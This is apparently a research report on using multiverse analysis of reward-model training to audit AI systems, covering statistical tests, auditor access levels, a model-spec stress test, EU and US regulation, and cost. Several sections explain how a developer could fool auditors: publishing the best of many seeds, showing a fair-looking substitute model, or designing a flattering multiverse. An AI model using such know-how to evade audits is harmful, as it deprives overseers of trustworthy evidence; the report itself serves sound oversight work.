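Testing whether a pipeline choice matters requires no further training. If the filter had no effect with either base model, the labels "filter 1" and "filter 2" would be interchangeable among runs with the same base model. Researchers can therefore reassign the labels in every possible way and count how often they separate the runs as strongly as the real labels do. In the worked example, each base model's four runs can be divided between the filters in six ways, which gives 36 combinations across the two models.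 Four of these separate the runs as strongly as the real labels do, so the p-value is 4/36, or 0.11. With two seeds, the p-value cannot reach 0.05 however large the effects are, but with three it can be as low as 0.01.

Researchers can also randomly reassign the labels "agency" and "communion" among the words and recalculate the outcome for the existing models, which takes little compute. This tests whether a model treats the two categories differently, but not whether the labellers or the pipeline caused the difference. It also assumes the words are otherwise similar, so a difference in how common the words in each category are could produce a significant result.

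### Can small models stand in for large ones?

If training compute falls in proportion to model size, the full design with 3-billion-parameter models would take about 26,000 GPU-hours. With 70-billion-parameter models, which each took 1,280 GPU-hours to train in *RewardBench 2*, it would take about 1.4 million. Most researchers could therefore run the full design only on small models.

Small models seem to be a reasonable guide to whether a difference exists, though perhaps not to how large it will be. The contrast between "freedom" and "love" that Christian and colleagues found in small base models also appeared in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but its magnitude changed.

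They can also get the direction wrong. *RewardBench 2* trained reward models from Tulu at two sizes, first on Tulu's preference data alone and then on that data combined with Skywork. The table shows how many points Skywork added to each score.

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| Following precise instructions | +3.2 | +4.4 |
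| Mathematics | −4.4 | +2.2 |
| Safety | +8.7 | +3.8 |
| Staying on topic | +17.6 | +14.6 |
| Several correct answers | +4.5 | +10.0 |
| Average | +4.7 | +6.0 |

The smaller model correctly predicts that the additional data help on average and that the largest gain is in staying on topic. It gets the direction wrong for mathematics and factual accuracy, but those differences are small enough that they could be noise. The researchers also tried fewer settings for the larger models.

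A multiverse analysis that uses little data could exaggerate the importance of the base model. Ahrabian and colleagues compared 40 base models on one small dataset and acknowledge that some might behave differently with more data. The gap that Christian and colleagues measured between Llama and Gemma also depended on the number of comparisons.

One compromise is to run the full design on small models and then repeat a few universes at full size. Checking the interaction between base model and filter from the worked example would take four universes with two seeds each, or 10,240 GPU-hours at 70 billion parameters. Researchers should choose some of the repeated universes at random. If they repeat only the most striking results, the effects will tend to shrink even if model size makes no difference, because some were large by luck.

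### Can AI agents propose and run the universes?

AI agents already carry out multiverse analyses of ordinary research data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) the same stock market data and six hypotheses to test. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while a similar study with 164 human teams required about 27 years of work.

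Like human analysts, the agents disagreed because they made different defensible choices. For example, those that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 per cent. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly reduced the spread of their estimates. Seeing the five top-rated reports reduced it a lot, but mostly because agents copied the methods in those reports.

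The agents used a narrower range of methods than people did. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used the method that 58 per cent of the human teams had chosen, although the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. Agents based on the same model also tended to make the same choices. To measure market efficiency, 87 per cent of the Sonnet agents used one statistic and all the Opus agents used another. In a test with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 measured volume in shares, so their results varied much less than those of the Claude agents. Someone who used only the OpenAI agents could have mistaken their agreement for evidence that the finding was robust.

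Gao and Xiao therefore stopped relying on independent agents to discover the options. In their second system, one agent lists the options for a published study and another rejects the invalid ones. A third writes code to run the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviews the code before anyone uses the results. For ten published papers, the agents proposed 1,857 options, and the second agent rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The analyses produced 1,755 estimates. The median cost per paper was $56, and the median agent time was 3.2 hours.

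The same division of work would suit a reward model. Agents could collect options from published training recipes, check which are compatible, write the training code and monitor the runs. At these prices, their work would add little to the cost of a large multiverse, but it would not reduce the cost of training, which is the main obstacle.

However, mistakes would take more compute to fix. The reviewing agents in Gao and Xiao's system found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. One agent had described an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, which would have produced plausible but wrong numbers. Rerunning a regression after such an error takes almost no compute, but repeating 1,080 training runs could take another 69,120 GPU-hours. Agents or people should therefore review the code and test it on a few short runs before the full training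 begins.

It is harder to check whether the list of options is complete. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) finds that changing either the underlying model or the methodological outlook in agents' instructions leads to different but defensible conclusions. Using agents from several developers, with different instructions, should therefore produce a wider list. But in an experiment described in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose among possible analyses, about a third of 1,120 items recovered from agents' analyses did not fit a list of choices fixed in advance, and at least one unlisted decision changed the conclusion. In a reward model, such a decision might be how the code shortens long responses or where it places the end-of-text marker. Researchers could look for these decisions by having several agents independently write the training code from the same description,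 then comparing the results before settling on a design.

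## What could such an analysis add to an audit?

The design above assumes that the researchers control the training. An auditor, someone outside the development team who checks a system against a standard or against the developer's claims, usually receives a finished model and tests it. A good test can establish that this model scores candid answers above tactful ones. It cannot answer three further questions:

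- Would another defensible build of the system reward the same things?
- Which choice made the most difference?
- Did the developer pick the reported result from many?

For example, an external audit in 2024 found that the Catalan system for predicting reoffending missed many people who went on to reoffend, and that its rate of false alarms differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. The audit could not show whether another model would have avoided these faults. Singh and Castillo then searched for alternatives and found models that were more accurate than the one in use and had smaller gaps between groups. They also had about 17 times as much data as the prisons had used for training, so better choices probably explain only part of the improvement.

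Publishing only the highest-scoring of many models can mislead even when every published number is correct. Suppose a developer trains 20 reward models that differ only in their seeds, and their scores on an honesty test average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest score will typically be about 0.56. If the developer publishes only that model, anyone who repeats the training with a new seed should still expect a score of 0.50.

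How many of these questions an auditor can answer depends on access.

| Access | Would a rebuild reward the same things? | Which choice mattered most? | Did the developer pick the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | No evidence | Evaluation choices only | Shows whether other evaluations give a different result |
| Checkpoints and development logs | For variants the developer trained | Where two runs differ in one choice | Yes, if the records are complete |
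| Right to retrain | For all listed options | For all listed options | Partly, by repeating the recipe with new seeds |

### Scores only

An auditor who can only submit text and receive scores cannot vary a reward model's training, but can vary the prompts, the word lists, the length of the answers and the way of summarising the scores, and then publish every result. This is the usual protection against fairness hacking. If a developer's published figure is higher than nearly all the others, the developer has to explain why that evaluation is the right one.

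The same approach works for the policy, where even the scoring rule can be a judgement call. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested the capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra. The model refuses dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating the model's abilities but avoids missing a dangerous one. Martino Lena considers this choice defensible and objects only that OpenAI's report does not distinguish it from a technical decision.

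Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50. Its success rate is 80 per cent if refusals count as successes, 30 per cent if they count as failures, and 60 per cent if the auditor leaves them out. Someone who receives only one of these percentages can't calculate the other two, so even this lowest level of access should include individual results.

Even a thorough evaluation covers only one trained model. A preference for candour that survives every change of wording could still disappear if the model were retrained with a different seed. The auditor also has to trust that the model being tested is the one used to train the AI system. Simson and colleagues cite earlier work on "fairwashing", in which a developer shows auditors a fair-looking model in place of an unfair one. With a reward model, the auditor can keep a set of scores and later check that the model used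 in training gives the same ones.

### Comparing finished models

An auditor who has no right to retrain models can still compare existing ones. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, a project led by participants in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They studied model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. A specification might require a model both to assume good intentions and to stay within safety limits, with no guidance for when these principles conflict.

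The test had four steps:

1. Take pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and generate requests that make it hard to satisfy both. This produced over 300,000 scenarios.
2. Collect answers from twelve models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
3. Have language models, mostly Claude, score how far each answer favours a value, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it).
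4. Calculate the standard deviation of the twelve scores as a measure of disagreement.

If six models score 4 and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1. If half score 6 and half score 0, it is 3, the largest possible value. One scenario was about whether an internet company should charge less in poor rural areas than in rich cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

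At least two models differed meaningfully in more than 220,000 scenarios, and in more than 70,000 some models favoured a value that others opposed. These figures do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every scenario to force a conflict. A scenario also counted if just one of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve models differed.

Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's public specification. Scenarios in which all five broke it were 5 to 13 times as common when disagreement among the models was high. The researchers attribute this to contradictions or ambiguities in the specification, which many of these scenarios expose. For example, if a request could serve either legitimate research or an attack, answering may break a safety rule, and refusing may break the rule about good intentions.

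Whether some answers count as violations depends on which model judges them. Three language models assessed compliance, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of an answer that pushed back against the user, while Claude Sonnet 4 objected that the user had only asked for a text to be reworked. An auditor could treat the choice of judge as part of the evaluation design and report the violation rate under each judge.

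The stress test is good at finding requests for which a specification gives too little guidance. It cannot trace a disagreement to a pipeline choice, because models from different developers differ in nearly every choice at once. Claude models consistently gave more weight to ethical responsibility, and OpenAI's tended to favour efficiency. The cause could be the specification, the pretraining data, the labellers or the training method. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that factors other than gaps in the specifications probably contributed. Even the five OpenAI models, which they judged against a single specification, are different products, not controlled variants of one pipeline.

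A multiverse analysis could then use the scenarios with the most disagreement to test reward models that differ in only one choice. These scenarios would exaggerate the overall spread, so researchers should also include a sample of ordinary prompts and report the results for the two sets separately.

### Checkpoints and development logs

Developers rarely train just one reward model. They try several learning rates, compare datasets and abandon runs with disappointing results. An auditor with access to the saved models can run the same test on all of them, which takes little compute. The auditor can also check the logs to see how many candidates there were and which measure the developer used to choose between them. Choosing the most accurate candidate is normal practice, but it is a problem if the developer chooses a candidate by its honesty score and later advertises that score.

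But these models are a poor substitute for a designed multiverse. Simson and colleagues explain that adaptive tuning, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, gives an unrepresentative sample of the possible settings, so it is unsuitable for judging how much a particular choice matters. If a developer tried one high learning rate, disliked the result and then ran 30 models at low rates, the archive would make the system look more stable than it is.

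Developers also tend to change several things at once. Suppose two runs with an old base model and old data have agency scores of 0.30 and 0.34, and two with a new base model and new data score 0.55 and 0.59. The average rose by 0.25, but we can't tell whether the base model or the data caused it. Training the two missing combinations would separate the effects, so a little retraining can make an existing archive of runs much more informative.

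Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during a training run, need similar care. They can show when a preference appeared and whether it was still changing at the end, as in the experiments with Llama and Gemma. But ten checkpoints from one run count as one universe, because they share a base model, a dataset and a seed. A checkpoint from halfway through also differs from a complete run of half the length if the learning rate was scheduled to fall later.

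Missing records are harder to deal with. A developer may have deleted failed runs to save storage, or removed ones with embarrassing results. An auditor can partly check for this by comparing the logs with computing bills. If the bills show 10,000 GPU-hours of reward-model training and the logged runs account for 6,000, the auditor can ask about the other 4,000.

### The right to retrain

An auditor with the right to retrain can start by repeating the published recipe with new seeds. If the developer did not select the model by its honesty score, that score is equally likely to hold any rank among the original and the reruns, so with 19 reruns it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest. The test is not very sensitive. If the developer had picked the best of 20 seeds, the published model would beat all 19 reruns only about half the time (20/39). The test also cannot detect a developer who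 picked a flattering recipe, because rerunning that recipe would produce similar results.

To find out whether other defensible builds reward the same things, the auditor can draw universes at random from an agreed list, each with a new seed. Suppose all n of them support the developer's claim. The largest share of the multiverse that could plausibly contradict it, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

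The table shows the result for three sample sizes, along with the time needed to train 8-billion-parameter reward models at the rate used earlier.

| Universes retrained, all in agreement | Largest plausible share that disagrees | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 640 |
| 30 | 10% | 1,920 |
| 59 | 5% | 3,776 |

An audit of one broad claim can therefore use far fewer runs than the full design's 1,080. The percentages describe the agreed list, not the probability that the claim is true. If one of the sampled universes contradicts the claim, the auditor has a counterexample to examine.

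Working out which choice mattered most requires the designed multiverse, with its matched universes and repeated seeds. Because preference data can contain private conversations and developers guard their training code, the practical way to run this multiverse may be for the developer to train the models on its own machines while the auditor chooses the universes and observes the runs.

Even then, the auditor can't measure the effect of the pretraining seed, because they can hardly ask for a second pretraining run of a leading base model. Retrained reward models also show only what the system would have rewarded. To learn whether users would notice a difference, the auditor would have to train policies with at least a few of these reward models.

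### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the information such an audit would need. The European Commission's *Annex 4* lists the technical documentation the act requires for high-risk systems, which include tools for predicting reoffending. Providers must describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system is designed to optimise for, and any trade-offs they made to meet the act's requirements. For a system that learns values, the choice of labellers and base model would be hard to leave out of that description.

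Whether providers already have to comply with this duty depends on the outcome of EU negotiations over its start date. *Technical documentation (Annex IV)*, a guide for companies, gives the original date as 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027, and EU lawmakers were still negotiating when the guide appeared.

Annex XI covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. It also requires providers to document their key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions, and to state where the training data came from and how they selected it. Since 2 August 2026, as Martino Lena explains, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models by demanding documentation, running its own evaluations and requesting corrections.

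A rationale is weaker evidence than a comparison, because a provider can explain why it chose a base model without having trained a reward model on any other. Developers also make some choices without recognising them as choices, as Simson and colleagues point out, and a provider cannot document those. The act also requires high-risk systems to show an appropriate level of robustness. A multiverse analysis could provide evidence of this, though the act does not prescribe that method.

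Martino Lena argues that providers have too much freedom to decide which choices are worth disclosing. Most enforcement relies on a voluntary code of practice, and providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the act. The code specifies which stages of development providers must report on but largely lets them decide what is relevant. Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office publish its own list of the points at which developers must make value judgements. Providers would then state what they decided at each point and why. Such a list would be a good starting point for a multiverse, because the developer under audit would not have written it.

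The US Congress is considering three bills on the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that only the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. The other two, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises safety frameworks, incident reporting, more transparency and civil penalties.

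None of this clearly gives evaluators more than the first level of access. A government employee can work in a company's office and still receive only a finished model. Neither the announcement nor the account by Hashim and colleagues mentions development logs or a right to order retraining. The bill could open the logs indirectly, because it would let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. Evaluators could hardly check such limits without seeing training records. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

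The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, shows how an audit can be independent and still miss learned values. It required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, with no financial ties in either direction. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own published framework for catastrophic risk, defined as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. It would not check whether a reward model favours individual goals over relationships. However, verification organisations applying for a licence had to propose their own methods for assessing developers, so one could have included a multiverse analysis where learned values affect a catastrophic risk.

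Some audits will start before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The access these auditors negotiate may matter more in the near term than any of the bills.

### Cost

At the prices assumed earlier, the computing for a full multiverse would cost about $138,000 for reward models with 8 billion parameters and about $2.8 million for models with 70 billion. The July text of the FRONTIER Act limited its outside assessments to companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. The larger multiverse would cost about 0.03 per cent of that minimum.

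This comparison slightly understates the method's cost. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their reward models, and they train in many rounds, so a change in an early round may require repeating the later ones. Staff time and delays before a release could also cost more than the chips. For the largest systems, a realistic audit would run only a few universes at full size, as described earlier, and also use the developer's existing runs. The cost is a good reason to reserve retraining for testing important claims, such as a developer's statement that its system reflects the preferences of a particular public.

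### Choosing a flattering multiverse

A developer who knows how the results will look can design the multiverse to get the result they want, through decisions that would each look reasonable in isolation. In the worked example with two base models and two filters, the four universes had average scores from 0.32 to 0.62. Leaving out base model B reduces that range from 0.30 to 0.10. A developer could also include three nearly identical learning rates, set the accuracy threshold just high enough to exclude a universe with an unwelcome result, or choose an outcome that training barely changes.

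Registering the set of universes in advance prevents some selective reporting, but it works less well here than in psychology, where researchers often register a plan before the data exist. An AI developer already has the data and the computers, so it could run the whole multiverse privately and then register only the universes with flattering results.

The auditor should therefore control part of the design. The developer could propose options, and the auditor could add others from published recipes or a regulator's list. Both would have to justify any exclusion. After registration, the auditor would choose the seeds and the sample of universes at random. The developer could still test the obvious options in private beforehand, but could not know exactly which models the audit would train. Auditors can also manipulate a multiverse, for example by adding poor options to widen the spread,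 so the same rules should apply to them.

### Interpreting the spread

If half of the universes favour candour and half favour tact, the auditor learns that the developer's choices determine which one the reward model favours, and the developer can no longer present the result simply as what people want. Such a wide spread does not show which model is right, so choosing between them still requires an argument or new evidence, such as fresh judgements on the prompts where they disagree. When the disagreement comes from different groups of labellers, the audit can at most reveal the developer's choice between those groups.

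An auditor has to measure the spread, because equally accurate models are not always inconsistent. The models for predicting reoffending, for example, agreed far more than the theoretical minimum. But a narrow spread is easier to misread than a wide one. Those models largely made the same mistakes, as ensembles of reward models have done, so a regulator should not treat agreement within a multiverse as proof of good values.

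Two checks reduce this risk. The auditor can compare the models with evidence from outside the multiverse, such as new judgements from the population the developer says it represents. The auditor can also train a few models on deliberately altered preferences and see whether the outcome changes. If it does not, the narrow spread may only mean that the test is insensitive.

### What a report should disclose

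A reader who was not present at the audit needs enough information to judge the choice of universes as well as the results. A report should disclose at least the following:

- **Claim and outcome:** the statement under test, the prompts and scoring rule, and the date on which the auditor fixed them.
- **Options:** every choice that varied, the reason for each option, who proposed it, and the important choices that stayed fixed.
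- **Moral choices:** whose preferences each set of universes represents, with separate results for each group.
- **Selection:** how many reward models the developer trained before the released one, and which measure decided between them.
- **Exclusions:** how many universes the auditor planned, trained and dropped, with the accuracy rule and the number of failed runs.
- **Results:** the score of every universe and seed under every registered evaluation, with the released model marked on the specification curve.
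- **Causes:** the size of each choice's effect in the original units, alongside its share of the variance and its main interactions.
- **Access:** what the auditor could see and retrain, who ran the training, who paid, and how the test models differ in size from the real system.
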